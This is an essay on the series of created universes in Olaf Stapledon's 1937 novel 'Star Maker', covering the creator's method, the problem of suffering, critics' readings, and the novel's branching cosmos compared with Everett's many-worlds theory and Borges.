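# The succession of created universes in Olaf Stapledon's "Star Maker"

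## The novel and how its creator makes one cosmos after another

Olaf Stapledon's "Star Maker" (1937) is a history of the universe in the form of a novel. Towards the end, the narrator meets the Star Maker, the being who made the universe, and then has a vision of everything else it has made. Stapledon calls each of these works a "cosmos", meaning a complete universe with its own time and laws. The Star Maker started with a cosmos as simple as a drum-beat, made ours somewhere in the middle, and finished with an "ultimate cosmos" that the narrator can barely follow. The succession takes up about thirty pages of a book of more than three hundred, and later readers have seen it as, among other things, a forerunner of many-universe physics.

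Stapledon (1886–1950) came from near Liverpool and studied at Oxford and Liverpool. He spent eighteen months in a shipping office before lecturing extramurally for Liverpool University, according to the biography on Hachette's page for *Nebula Maker*. He was a philosopher before he was a novelist, as Barry Dainton notes in *Life without Space*, and he kept teaching philosophy for much of his career. His best-known earlier book, "Last and First Men" (1930), follows the human species across two billion years. "Star Maker" covers that entire history in one paragraph, as Gerry Canavan points out in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration* (2016). Stapledon wrote in the preface to "Star Maker" that by the standards of the novel it was "remarkably bad", and that it was really no novel at all.

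### A man on a hill

The narrator is an Englishman who goes out one night to the hill above his suburb, brooding on his marriage and on a sick world. As a church clock begins to strike midnight, his imagination carries him off the Earth. He drifts among the stars as a viewpoint without a body. On another planet he learns to share the mind of an inhabitant, who then travels on with him. Each world they visit adds more companions, and in time the travellers think as one. The "I" of the story keeps growing by telepathy, from a party of explorers to a mind that spans galaxies.

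The narrator eventually grows into the cosmical mind, a single mind formed when rather more than half the population of many million galaxies has joined together. By then the stars have burnt out, and the surviving peoples live inside the hollowed cores on what energy remains. For one moment, brief by its own standards, the cosmical mind faces the Star Maker. It seems to see a blinding star at the centre of a four-dimensional sphere whose surface is the three-dimensional universe. It expects love, but the Star Maker looks it over as an artist looks over a finished piece, seeing the flaws in the conception and already wanting to start on something else. The light strikes the cosmical mind down, but in that light it has glimpsed "cosmos beyond cosmos", and the vision of the creations is an attempt to recover the glimpse. When the vision ends, the man wakes on the hill, and the clock strikes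 eleven more times.

Stapledon gives the reader only an indirect account of the glimpse. Even the cosmical mind could not hold on to what it saw. Its blinded imagination produced a substitute, which the narrator calls a symbol, a myth and a crazy dream. The narrator, human again, remembers only some of this substitute, and says he has written it down many times and destroyed the result. After waking he decides the vision must be false in its details and perhaps in its whole form, though perhaps true "in temper". Robert Branham, in an abstract in Science Fiction Studies' *The Science Fiction of Olaf Stapledon* (1982), connects this indirectness with what Stapledon called "agnostic mysticism", the outlook that spiritual insight matters a great deal but nobody can describe it reliably.

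The narrator disowns the particulars of these cosmoses, so they are not hypotheses, even where a reader finds a modern physical theory in one. Stapledon still chose the particulars with care. He thought in terms of philosophical problems, and many of the creations look like worked answers to one.

They also came out of years of drafting. The University of Liverpool Special Collections & Archives' *Manuscript of discarded version of Star Maker* has 104 pages, while the same archive's *Complete holograph manuscript of Star Maker* has 369. The discarded version was published as "Nebula Maker" in 1976, long after Stapledon's death. It was apparently written in the mid-1930s, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Stapledon, Olaf*. It too begins with a man on a hill and a vision of the birth of the universe, but its subject is the nebulae, the vast clouds that come before the stars. The nebulae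 are alive and split into peaceful and warlike camps. Two of them, Bright Heart and Fire Bolt, stand for Christianity and Marxism in what Canavan calls a painfully obvious allegory. In the published book, the living nebulae appear only in a short episode, where they die of a disease inherent in their nature, the process that turns them into stars.

Stapledon seems to have planned the succession of universes early in his work on the novel. Among his papers, Canavan found notes, probably from about 1932 to 1934, with a page that appears to describe a sequence of universes created and destroyed. Stapledon tried out the title "Brave New Cosmos" there, a nod to Aldous Huxley's recent "Brave New World". The date is only a good guess, based on the position of the notes in Stapledon's files and their likeness to other papers. The last chapters, where the series appears, may still have changed a lot.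 In the preface, Stapledon thanks three readers for criticism that made him rewrite many chapters, but he does not say which ones.

### How the Star Maker works

The Star Maker has two aspects. As the eternal spirit he is perfect, stands outside time and contemplates all his works together. As a creator he starts as a restless, enormously powerful child with no clear idea of what he wants, and he grows up. The narrator admits that no human being can conceive how both could be true of one spirit, but he gives a reason to think that both must be. A perfect spirit has to contain every possible creation in its achieved form, and a creation is achieved only if somebody conceives it and carries it out, which takes time. The eternal spirit therefore needs a finite side that works through the series, one cosmos after another. The creatures are figments of the spirit, but without them he would have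 no being.

The novel distinguishes two kinds of time. Each cosmos has its own cosmical time, in which its events happen. The Star Maker lives, works and grows in another time. From there he can look at a finished cosmos from outside and see all its ages at once, much as someone holding a finished novel can open it at any page while the characters still live from one day to the next. One cosmos is therefore earlier or later than another only in the Star Maker's life. The drum-beat cosmos did not exist at any date in our past, however remote.

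The Star Maker begins each cosmos by drawing a medium from his own unconscious substance and shaping it according to a plan. Then he watches the plan go wrong, because the medium is the eternal spirit itself, the part of him that he does not yet know, and it has tendencies of its own. These may be logical, physical, biological or psychological, and they obstruct what he meant to do and suggest something better. Once he has learned from the cosmos and outgrown it, he brings it to a close, considers its whole career from outside its time, sets it aside and broods on the next one. In Stapledon's telling, the Star Maker matures only through this process, because he wakes by means of the awareness that his creatures achieve. His purpose becomes clear to him gradually. By the end of his maturity he wants to bring out everything the medium can yield, in works whose parts are as varied as possible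 while still in harmony.

Immaturity, the character of the medium, and logic all limit the young creator. He can make the most surprising laws of nature, but he cannot make twice two equal five.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem raised a difficulty that Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* presents as a dilemma. Either the Star Maker creates freely or he carries out rules higher than himself. If he is free, his conduct shows that play and beauty move him and that his creatures' happiness does not. If he follows higher rules, it remains a mystery why the cosmos had to develop as it did. The myth places only logic above the Star Maker, yet he is not free in the ordinary sense, because the medium he works in has a character that he did not choose and cannot at first see. The rules come from his own nature. This weakens the dilemma but doesn't explain why the eternal spirit has these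 tendencies. The claim that a perfect spirit contains all possible creations comes closest to an answer, and it might explain why every sort of universe eventually appears. It would not explain their order, or why the Star Maker needs so many attempts to mature.

### From a drum-beat to the first minds

Stapledon's narrator remembers little of the earliest creations, because most of them lie beyond human thought. He calls the first a "toy cosmos". The infant Star Maker conceives two qualities, something like sound and silence, and makes a rhythm from these alone. This cosmos has time but no space, matter or life. He develops the beat into a more complex, flickering rhythm, and while contemplating it he sees that subtler work is possible and wants to attempt it. A rhythm cannot satisfy that wish, so he ends this cosmos. This is the cycle in its simplest form, because the creation limits him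 only through its own simplicity.

The next universes are physical toys. In one of them the patterns imitate life and individuality, and the narrator is unsure whether they are only imitating it. Then life clearly appears in a cosmos that the Star Maker perceives much as people perceive music, as a sequence of qualities that differ in pitch and intensity. He plays with it happily, inventing melody and counterpoint. Before he has worked out all the patterns it allows, some of the themes begin to behave in ways that his rules do not permit. Their life came from the medium rather than from him, and this is the first time that the medium's own properties have overridden his rules.

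The Star Maker watches the rebels with great interest and does not correct them. They give him ideas that they could never carry out themselves, so this cosmos has to end, as the first did. He ends it in a new way, by making the last state of the music lead straight back into its first, so that its time forms a closed ring. The living themes never reach a final event, even though the Star Maker has finished with them and moved on in his own time, which is distinct from theirs.

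Next the Star Maker tries to do on purpose what had happened by accident. He puts something of his own perception and will into the medium, so that certain patterns of quality become the bodies of minds that can perceive one another. He seems to intend them to cooperate in producing the harmony he has designed, but each tries instead to remake the whole cosmos in its own form. They fight with self-righteous conviction, and when they are damaged they feel pain, which the Star Maker had apparently never experienced or imagined. He watches with surprise and, the narrator thinks, an almost diabolical glee, until they have reduced the cosmos to chaos.

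The creatures' will ruins this plan, because he gave each of them a share of his own urge to shape a universe, and a universe has room for only one such urge. Pain is a by-product that he had not foreseen but does not regret, and the suffering of creatures recurs until the end of the series. He never again ignores the possibility of life for long, although he sometimes returns to purely physical designs, seemingly out of disgust with biology.

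### Pitch as space

Many of the early universes are physical but have no space. Quite a few are musical, and in these a dimension of pitch takes the place of space. A creature's body is a fairly stable pattern of tones, about as flexible as a human body, and it moves by going up or down the scale. Two creatures can pass through each other like trains of waves on a pond, but they can also grapple and tear each other's "tonal tissues". The Star Maker's power directly produces simple patterns throughout the cosmos, which more complex creatures must absorb to live. The intelligent species wrench pieces out of the fixed tonal surroundings and make them into tools for increasing this food supply. Such worlds advance as far as handicrafts and an art that combines song, dance and verse. They also produce the first philosophy in the series, which Stapledon describes as "rather Pythagorean", after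 the Greek school that explained the world by number and musical harmony.

True space develops from this arrangement in two steps. In one musical cosmos the creatures can also move "sideways". To human listeners, a theme can seem to come nearer or retreat as its loudness and timbre change, but these creatures really do approach and withdraw, until they vanish out of earshot. As they move, their tonal surroundings change continuously. Dainton observes that this second dimension allows two beings at the same pitch to occupy different places. In a later cosmos, the creatures experience this sideways movement as truly spatial.

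After that the Star Maker tries out Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometries with various numbers of dimensions. Some spaces are infinite and others finite but without an edge. Some expand, as ours does, and others contract until everything in them meets at a point and disappears. Some early universes are a continuous fluid in which solid creatures swim. Others begin as a single lowly organism that divides into ever smaller and more wakeful descendants, and in a few of these the creatures eventually become too small to have a brain. Time is more basic than space in nearly all the universes. The Star Maker makes some static ones without time, but they exclude life and give him little use for his skill, and he soon abandons them.

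Stapledon had also explored the musical universe in more detail in his short story "A World of Sound", published in 1936 in a fundraising anthology for a Liverpool children's hospital. A dreamer enters such a universe and finds it fairly pleasant until a beast of prey eats him. Its two dimensions are pitch and a "level" dimension of near and far, in which a full-bodied timbre means "near" and a faint one means "far".

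Dainton compares these worlds with a famous chapter of academic philosophy. In *Individuals* (1959), the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson asked whether a being that experienced only sounds and no space could have reason to believe in things that exist while it does not perceive them. People ordinarily rely on space for this, since they can think of the kitchen table as still there while they are somewhere else. As a substitute for space, Strawson proposed a "master-sound", a tone of constant loudness that the listener always hears and whose varying pitch gives the listener's position. Dainton illustrates the idea with the Beatles' "Hey Jude". Suppose the song is loudest at one pitch of the master-sound, fades as the listener moves away in either direction, and comes back whenever he returns. He would soon conclude that the song stays at that pitch whether he hears it or not, and Strawson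 found such a conclusion plausible.

Dainton knows of no direct evidence that Strawson got this from Stapledon, and reports some against it. Stephen Clark, a later head of philosophy at Liverpool and a long-time Stapledon enthusiast, twice asked Strawson whether he had ever read Stapledon, and both times Strawson said no. Strawson's son Galen, also a philosopher, has confirmed that as far as he knows his father did not read much science fiction. Dainton still thinks it would be a mistake to rule out influence. Strawson read fiction widely, entered university in 1937, the year "Star Maker" received enthusiastic reviews, and might have read the book and forgotten it.

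This shows only that Strawson had the opportunity to borrow the idea from Stapledon. If he read Stapledon and forgot, there is nothing to check. The likeness is also weak evidence, since anyone looking for a stand-in for space in a world of hearing will soon think of pitch. Strawson's text contains a more ordinary model, comparing the master-sound to the whistle of a radio in need of repair and movement along it to turning the tuning knob. The two men also had different aims. Stapledon assumes that his tonal creatures live among lasting objects and describes their farming, whereas Strawson wanted to know what would entitle such creatures to believe in those objects. Unless a letter or a marked-up copy turns up, it is sensible to take Strawson at his word.

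## Our cosmos, the ultimate cosmos and the suffering of the creatures

The first pain in the series surprises the Star Maker, but in the later immature works he begins to cause it deliberately. The narrator traces this to the Star Maker's habit of feeling both frustration and an odd satisfaction whenever the medium upsets a plan, as if the upset had fed a hunger he did not know he had. Eventually he turns this into a technique by splitting himself into two independent spirits that fight for control of a cosmos. The "good" spirit is his essential self, which wants to create living and spiritual forms and ever clearer awareness. The "evil" spirit is rebellious, destructive and cynical, and it can exist only as a parasite on what the good one makes.

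### Heaven, hell and evolution

The Star Maker uses this device repeatedly, and Stapledon describes two of the results. One is a set of three linked universes that the narrator finds "somewhat reminiscent of Christian orthodoxy". Generations of creatures live in the first universe, where the good spirit exhorts, helps, rewards and punishes them while the evil spirit deceives and tempts them. When they die, they pass into a timeless heaven or hell, where each experiences a single eternal moment, either of ecstatic understanding and worship or of extreme remorse.

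Most of these creatures are neither clever nor good, so hell soon fills up and heaven stays nearly empty. The good spirit, who pities them, then enters the first universe to redeem the sinners through his own suffering. This finally populates heaven but does not empty hell.

The narrator is horrified that the Star Maker torments these creatures for a weakness he gave them. The narrator tries several excuses. Perhaps the Star Maker torments only himself, since the creatures are figments of him, or perhaps he is trying to expel the evil from his own nature. Perhaps logic ties betrayal to remorse in any half-awakened mind. This last excuse is the most interesting because logic does bind the Star Maker, but it would explain only why a traitor feels remorse, not why it must last for ever. The narrator also wonders whether cruelty is a fault of youth, but rejects the idea because he already knows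 that the ruthlessness will reappear in the ultimate cosmos. He still worships the Star Maker, including the evil half. He compares himself to an infatuated lover who makes excuses, and asks whether there is something cruel in his own nature.

The other cosmos is more like our own. It begins as a purely physical world. Life emerges slowly and evolves towards intelligence, and both spirits shape every species. The good spirit makes organisms more complex, more individual and more aware. The evil spirit builds in small flaws that later prove deadly, such as weak digestion, unstable nerves or vulnerability to parasites, and arms lower species against the most advanced ones. Its cleverest trick is to let a useful adaptation keep developing after it has been perfected. Teeth grow until the animal can hardly eat, and horns curve round until they press on the brain. The same excess occurs in minds,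 when the urge to be an individual destroys society or the social urge crushes individuals.

Almost every species fails. On some worlds one reaches the human level, where the evil spirit turns its intelligence against its spiritual sensibility. If it has intelligence without sensibility, it masters nature and then becomes obsessed with power, which divides its society into the powerful and the enslaved. If it has only sensibility, it sinks into dreams.

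This sounds a lot like the Earth, and in the epilogue the narrator, awake again on his hill, sees the planet as an arena where two cosmical spirits are preparing to fight. Still, Stapledon places the cosmos of the rival designers before ours. Our cosmos includes many principles from earlier works, but when the narrator describes how the Star Maker made it, he mentions no evil spirit who could take the blame.

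### Our cosmos, made from the climax backwards

Before he makes our cosmos, the Star Maker sinks into a meditation that changes his nature. He looks over his earlier works with respect and impatience, and then begins what is in some ways his first mature one. He used to impose his ideas on the medium, but now he pays more attention to what it is suited to, while refusing its wilder demands.

He also starts with a finer medium, which is neither mind nor matter. Every part of it pervades every other part, yet the whole is no more than the sum of its parts. An individual spirit made from it is somehow both a distinct self and a mere figment of the whole.

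The narrator has already described the birth of our cosmos in historical order. The matter of ten million galaxies lies dormant in a point, the Star Maker says "Let there be light", and the point explodes. The narrator now describes it again in the order in which the Star Maker created it, which is nearly the reverse. The Star Maker had to create the first ages of every earlier cosmos before the later ones, but he can work on the ages of ours in any order, as a novelist can write the last chapter first.

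The Star Maker begins with a rough outline of the whole cosmos. At this stage space-time has no definite geometry and matter has no intricate laws. The trend of life is a little clearer, and the spiritual climax, the moment when the cosmical mind faces its maker, is already surprisingly definite. He works on that climax and neglects almost everything else. Once it is clear, he sketches the paths of mental growth that lead up to it. Then he turns to the biological evolutions and to the physics and geometry that could best bring it about. He keeps adjusting the climax as he works and can finish it only when the physics is almost complete.

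On this account, atoms and stars are as they are because a spiritual event in the far future required them. This method also makes the Star Maker more responsible for what happens before that event. In most earlier universes he set the principles and starting state, then watched. In ours he shapes the individual lives of humans and aliens in detail, so he can hardly claim not to have foreseen their suffering.

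As the Star Maker works, the narrator notices a new attitude in him. He still loves his creatures, but "without pity", and no longer has any desire to protect them from their own limits or from a harsh environment. He thinks that what is good in them lies in their being small and particular, in their "tortured balance between dullness and lucidity", and that rescuing them from this would annihilate them. When he has finished the cosmos, he sees, in the words of Genesis, that it is good, and he even feels reverence for it. He seems to be only an abstract power of creating beside this concrete thing, and he learns so much from it that he outgrows it. He puts it away among his other works with some reluctance.

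### Less pain, and then the worst of it

The narrator can follow very little of the many creations that come next, but he does notice how much their inhabitants suffer. In all of them the Star Maker seeks a rich, deep and harmonious kind of being. Sometimes he pursues it as he did in our cosmos, through an evolution that ends in a cosmical mind. In many creations he achieves it with far less effort and suffering by the creatures, and without what the narrator calls the "huge dead loss" of wasted lives. In others the suffering seems at least as bad as ours. However alien these later beings are, they all meet their fate with joy, even in pain and grief. The narrator calls this perhaps the most heartening fact in everything he experienced, but it does not hold in the last cosmos.

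The ultimate cosmos contains the essence of all the others, as the last movement of a symphony can gather up the earlier ones. Each earlier cosmos is to it roughly what a human being, or even a single atom, is to ours. Every cosmos the narrator has seen turns out to be one example of an immense class. The inhabitants of the ultimate cosmos are extremely diverse, and they fully understand themselves and one another.

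Among their joys he hears "griefs inconsolable". A few of these beings have the full power of insight but never receive the vision that would console them. They are as awake as the cosmical mind, so they suffer more keenly than creatures in lesser worlds, who are half asleep.

The narrator cries out that no glory of the eternal spirit could redeem such agony, even if the misery amounts to a few dark threads in a golden tapestry and all the rest is bliss. He can see that this cosmos is beautiful and perfectly formed, and that every agony in it eventually makes the mind of the whole more lucid, but this doesn't move him. The spirit of the ultimate cosmos faces the Star Maker and praises him in spite of her indignation. The Star Maker finds in her the fulfilment of his desire, and from their joy comes the eternal spirit, at once the source and the result of all finite things. The narrator rejects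 this and longs to be back among his own half-animal kind, fighting "the invincible tyrant whose mere thoughts are sentient and tortured worlds".

A light, rather than an argument, changes the narrator's mind. It reaches him as he shuts himself away, and it is the same light that struck down the cosmical mind. Through it he senses how the eternal spirit regards all lives. The spirit lives through them with understanding and even passion, but its sympathy is subordinate to contemplation, and it contemplates every horror with "cruel delight" and the fall of the virtuous with glee. The narrator feels anguish, and worships. He then withdraws even the word "contemplation", because it too is a human word and nobody can say anything true about the spirit.

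### Whether the suffering is justified

A theodicy is an attempt to justify a creator despite the suffering in the creation. Stapledon includes the elements of one throughout the vision, though he does not present them as a formal argument.

The best of them is the Star Maker's reason for loving without pity. If a creature's limits make it the particular creature it is, removing them cannot benefit it, because it would no longer exist. This is a fair reply to a creature that complains of being small, but a weaker one to a creature in agony. The creatures of the later universes are finite too, and many reach the same goal with much less pain, so the goal does not require as much pain as our universe contains.

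A defender could answer that the gentler universes contain different creatures, so they show that the Star Maker could make somebody happier, but not that he could have made us happier. This answer has merit, but it gives up the claim that our suffering serves a purpose. It implies only that we would not exist without the suffering, which may comfort people who are glad to exist but not the others. The defender also cannot explain the suffering by the Star Maker's inexperience. He may have needed practice before he could make the gentler universes, but he makes the ultimate cosmos at the height of his powers, and the suffering there is the most intense of all.

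The narrator also says that no individual tragedy in the ultimate cosmos is in vain, because each one adds to the lucidity of the cosmical spirit. He doesn't say this of our cosmos, and his words about wasted lives imply that it is false here. Even in the ultimate cosmos, only the spirit of the whole gains this lucidity, and the tormented beings have no vision to console them.

His protest on their behalf is also oddly narrow. As the cosmical mind, he had looked calmly on the griefs of his own small members, thinking them minor compared with what he himself added to reality. He rebels when the victims are minds of his own rank. If the protest is right, it is hard to see why it should not also cover the smaller minds, who may feel less but also gain less in return for their suffering.

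The boldest defence comes when the cosmical mind first meets the Star Maker. It protests that the creature is nobler than its maker, since it loves and he does not, and then feels ashamed. It decides that a creator who loved his creature would be loving only a part of himself, whereas a creature who worships reaches beyond itself. The creature's virtue is therefore to love and worship, and the creator's is to create. But the Star Maker does love his creatures when he makes our cosmos, and he reveres that cosmos as his teacher. If the creatures are separate enough to teach him, he can also wrong them. Even if they are only parts of him, and their pain is also his, it is no milder for them.

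Lem's *On Stapledon's Star Maker* (1987) presents a dilemma in which the creator is either free and puts beauty before happiness, or bound by unexplained rules. The dilemma has most force here. The reply that only his own substance binds the Star Maker works fairly well for the first battling minds, whose pain he had not foreseen, but not for the cosmos with the hell, which he set up on purpose. The tempting spirit there is a part of him that he chose to let loose. A defender could still say that cruelty belongs to the eternal spirit's nature, and the narrator comes close to saying this at the end, but that would explain the suffering without excusing it.

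Lem judged the book a great failure despite its unprecedented scope. According to the abstract in Science Fiction Studies, he found a deep contradiction in the idea that the glory of the creation is connected to the creatures' willingness to accept their own destruction. The cosmical mind accepts its own destruction, declaring that it is more than enough to have been a "rough sketch" for some better creation. But it can consent only for itself, and the narrator reports no such consent from the tormented beings of the ultimate cosmos.

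Philmus (1984), in *Undertaking Stapledon*, attributes the difficulty to two standpoints. Human suffering is a tragedy when seen within time, but from the Star Maker's timeless standpoint it is a brief episode in a divine comedy, the completion of his perfect spirit. This describes well how the vision works, but it leaves open which standpoint should count. The narrator has tried both, and when he wakes he calls his marriage the solid ground of existence.

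### Devil, artist or bungler

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis told the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke that "Star Maker" ended in "sheer devil worship", in a letter that the Mythopoeic Society's *narnia to space odyssey* dates to 7 December 1943. In a 1938 letter, which appears in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *C.S. Lewis’ 1st SciFi Fan Letters* (2019), Lewis had named "Last and First Men" and an essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane as what had immediately spurred him to write his own space novel. Both seemed to him to have a "desperately immoral outlook", which he tried to pillory in his villain, Weston.

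Lewis read the book correctly. The narrator says outright that he adores both the good and the evil in the Star Maker, and the spirit he finally bows to enjoys the ruin of good people. Christians believe that God deserves worship because he is good.

Stapledon meant something else by "worship". In the preface he calls it a valuable but damaged word and uses it for an experience of detachment from all private, social and racial ends. The experience brings "a kind of piety toward fate", but he dismisses it as a sham if it does not also produce the will to serve humanity. An essay in the magazine Chronicles describes his attitude as an "agnostic piety", a determination to bless what exists even when it almost freezes the heart. Such worship is closer to awe than to approval, and the narrator returns from it worrying about fascism. This seems a good reply to Lewis, but if worship does not imply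 that the Star Maker is good, then the narrator's return to worship, which is all that ended his revolt, is no evidence that the suffering is justified.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell reviewed the novel admiringly, and reportedly approved of the maker as an artist. The narrator calls the spirit's judgement an artist's "keen appraisal". Stapledon had already been thinking along these lines in his notes for a speech of March 1934, which Canavan found among his papers. There he wanted the "Cosmical Drama" to be enjoyed and duly completed by someone, whether God, man or another. Comparing the Star Maker to an artist makes his detachment easier to understand, but it leaves out that his creatures, unlike a painter's paint, can feel and so may be owed something.

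In part V of David Hume's "Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion" (1779), the sceptic Philo argues that, for all anyone can tell by looking, the world might be the first crude attempt of an "infant deity" who later abandoned it in shame. Philo also imagines a maker who botches many worlds over an eternity while slowly improving. Stapledon calls the young Star Maker an "infant deity" too, and as a philosopher he could easily have known the passage, but without a letter or note to show that he borrowed from it, this is only a resemblance.

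Stapledon also uses the idea differently from Philo, who wants to stop people from inferring a perfect God from an imperfect world. Stapledon keeps the perfect God and makes the infant a phase of him, so he has to reconcile the infant's mistakes with God's perfection, a problem that Philo avoids.

Robert Crossley, Stapledon's biographer, sees the Star Maker as "a failed artist, eternally discontent with his work". In the passage that Canavan quotes, Crossley adds that Stapledon may have projected his own sense of artistic shortcoming onto the character. The description fits the Star Maker for almost the whole series of universes, but not at the end, when the last cosmos gives him what he wanted. If he fails there, the failure is moral, and the narrator gives no sign that the Star Maker minds.

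Canavan thinks the failure is Stapledon's. Each time the narrator moves up a level, from the planet to the galaxy, the cosmos and the whole series of universes, he hopes the larger view will make sense of the losses below, but he finds the same losses on a larger scale. Canavan mainly has death and decay in mind, and suffering fits the pattern less neatly. Many of the later universes contain much less suffering. The pattern returns in the ultimate cosmos, because a mind capable of the highest insight loses more when it is shut out.

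Canavan also likens the Star Maker to the gods of "King Lear", who kill people for sport as boys kill flies. The comparison fits the infant Star Maker, who gloated over his first battling minds, better than the later maker of our cosmos, who loves what he hurts. But Canavan is probably right that Stapledon never felt he had solved the problem. In "Darkness and the Light" (1942), the most advanced scientists of a future Earth discover that the universe is a melting snowflake, which brawling titans may trample at any moment. Instead of worshipping the titans, people plan a species-wide hunger strike in the hope of destroying them, but the plan comes to nothing.

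## The branching cosmos and theories of many universes

Readers who worry less about the Star Maker's morals tend to admire how many universes he makes, and several have credited Stapledon with foreseeing the multiverse. The term covers any collection of universes, whatever separates them, and the novel contains at least five kinds of multiverse.

The cosmoses in the main series follow one another in the Star Maker's own time, and each is normally closed off from the rest. But some of the early works are groups of linked universes with very different physics, and the same creatures live in one after another. In each universe, a creature has a body native to it and faint memories of its earlier lives, which it easily misreads. The cosmos with the heaven and the hell is a group of three such universes. Even without such links, some creatures feel a vague echo of the experience or temperament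 of a counterpart in another cosmos.

Our own cosmos breaks up through distance. After the last minds have died, each dead galaxy shrinks into a single lump of rock, and the lumps drift too far apart to affect one another physically. With no minds left to keep up telepathic contact either, each lump is in effect "a wholly distinct universe", and its time has stopped because nothing in it changes any more. In a close parallel from modern astronomy, every galaxy outside our own small group will eventually pass beyond the reach of any signal if the expansion of space keeps accelerating.

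The ultimate cosmos adds another kind of plurality by showing that each earlier cosmos is one member of "a myriad-fold class", so the apparent series of single universes is a series of types. Stapledon compares such a class to a biological species and also to all the atoms of one element. Since the members of a species vary while the atoms of an element are nearly alike, the comparisons leave open whether our cosmos has many variants or many near-copies.

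Finally, histories can multiply inside one cosmos. Stapledon leads up to this idea through some experiments with time.

### More than one dimension of time

Several of the creations after ours have two or more dimensions of time. Two such dimensions can be pictured as the width and height of a sheet of paper. A creature lives for a short stretch across the sheet. At every moment it also has a dim, patchy view of an entire history of the cosmos running straight up the sheet, a different one each time.

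In some of these creations, creatures lead active lives in every dimension of time. One event then belongs to several histories and has to make sense in all of them, even though the creatures act spontaneously. The narrator marvels at the skill needed to make the histories fit together.

In another design, each creature lives a single life that zigzags through time, moving in one direction after a strong or moral choice and in another after a weak or immoral one. A creature that goes in both directions would be a small extension of this idea.

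British readers of the 1930s would have found some of this familiar. J. W. Dunne, an aeronautical engineer, had popularized the idea of extra time dimensions in "An Experiment with Time" (1927), which used them to explain dreams that seem to foretell events. Stapledon's morally guided zigzag is a different idea.

### The branching cosmos

In one "inconceivably complex" cosmos, a creature that faces several possible courses of action takes all of them. Each combination of the creatures' courses starts a new dimension of time with its own history of the cosmos.

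Suppose this cosmos contains three creatures, each with two options. Their choices can combine in 2³ = 8 ways, so there are eight histories after one round. If each history still contains three creatures with two options each, it splits into eight again, making 64 histories after two rounds. After ten rounds there are 2³⁰ histories, or about a billion. The number of creatures matters as much as the number of rounds, because the exponent is the product of the two. If eight billion people each faced one yes-or-no choice, the number of resulting histories would have about 2.4 billion digits.

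Stapledon writes that "an infinity of distinct universes" comes out of every moment. This is an exaggeration, because finitely many creatures with finitely many options would produce only a finite number of universes.

Stapledon doesn't mention how branching affects morality. In the zigzag cosmos, making a good choice instead of a bad one takes a creature away from the bad one, but in the branching cosmos the bad act still happens in another history. The creature that commits it has the same past and an equal claim to be the original.

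### Everett's many worlds

Dainton writes that this passage "clearly anticipates" the many-worlds view in physics, and the cosmologist Katie Mack has made the same connection. Brian Johns, in *Star Maker by Olaf Stapledon* (2026), is more cautious, saying that the passage predates the formal theory by twenty years.

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state, which physicists use to calculate the chances of what they will observe. Left alone, the state changes smoothly according to a fixed equation, and it can combine alternatives. An electron, for instance, has a property called spin, which a detector always finds to be either up or down along the direction it tests. Before the measurement, the state can be a combination:

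a·(up) + b·(down)

In the simplest case, a and b are ordinary numbers whose squares add up to 1. In the usual textbook account, the measurement makes the state jump to one alternative, with probability a² for up and b² for down. This account works extremely well in practice, but a detector is made of atoms, and it is hard to see why it should obey a special rule that its atoms do not.

Hugh Everett, who was finishing his doctorate at Princeton, proposed in 1957 that the jump never happens. He applied the ordinary equation to the detector and the observer too, and got a larger combination:

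a·(spin up, observer sees "up") + b·(spin down, observer sees "down")

In each part the observer remembers one definite result. Once the difference between the parts has spread into the air, light and everything else nearby, they practically stop affecting each other and continue as separate histories. The many-worlds interpretation treats both histories as real. Everett called his proposal the "relative state" formulation, and the physicist Bryce DeWitt popularised the name "many worlds" in the 1970s.

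The two schemes share more than the idea of several universes. In both, an individual has many futures, all of them happen, and none is the only real one. Stapledon stated this idea clearly in 1937.

But Everett's branches do not come from choices. An atom in a lifeless galaxy may or may not decay in the next hour, and on Everett's view both histories happen, though nobody has decided anything. A decision also need not split the world in any significant way. If someone's brain reliably makes her prefer tea to coffee, she takes tea in nearly all the branches with significant weight.

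The phrase "that count" points to a larger difference. Everett's branches have weights, given by a² and b², which have to match the probabilities that physicists measure. Suppose the weight of "up" is 0.9, and a physicist measures ten electrons prepared in the same way. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results, each with its own branch. Only eleven of them contain nine or ten "ups", but those eleven have about 74 per cent of the total weight. Physicists who do such an experiment usually get nine or ten "ups", whereas someone who weighted all the branches equally would expect about five.

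Stapledon's rule gives only the number of histories. If our world branched according to that rule, and every branch counted equally, the frequencies physicists observe would make no sense. Critics of Everett object that it is unclear what probability could mean when every outcome occurs. His defenders have offered several answers, but the matter is not settled. This problem does not arise for Stapledon, because his branching cosmos has no probabilities to explain.

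The branching cosmos is also a different universe from ours, one of many in the series, and nothing in the novel suggests that people on Earth take every course open to them. Everett was describing our own universe, and his extra histories follow from the Schrödinger equation once wave function collapse is removed. Stapledon invented his for other reasons and does not connect them with quantum mechanics, although the theory was about ten years old when he wrote.

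Johns is therefore right about the date, and Dainton is right if he means the idea that all of a person's possible histories happen. But "clearly anticipates" is too strong as a claim about the physical theory. Stapledon best anticipated a popular misreading of Everett's many-worlds theory, in which the universe splits whenever somebody makes a decision.

There is no known evidence that Everett had read the novel, and no known acknowledgement credits Stapledon with the many-worlds interpretation. By contrast, the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed in 1960 that advanced civilisations might build shells around their suns to capture the energy, later wrote that he had taken the idea from Stapledon, in a passage that Dainton quotes. The many-worlds interpretation has serious defenders today but remains a minority view among physicists.

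### Borges and the forking paths

The case for influence is much better in literature. In "The Garden of Forking Paths", a story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, a spy visits an English scholar who has been studying a seemingly chaotic novel by the spy's great-grandfather, Ts'ui Pên. The scholar explains that in ordinary fiction a man who meets several alternatives chooses one and eliminates the others. In Ts'ui Pên's novel "he chooses—simultaneously—all of them", and so creates "diverse futures, diverse times", in the translation that Stephanie Burt quotes in *The Never-Ending Story* (2022).

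The literary scholar Dominic Moran, who wrote *Borges and the Multiverse* (2012), has traced this story to Stapledon. Matthew De Abaitua summarises the case in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, noting that Borges reviewed Stapledon and later cited the part of "Star Maker" about the creature that takes many courses at once.

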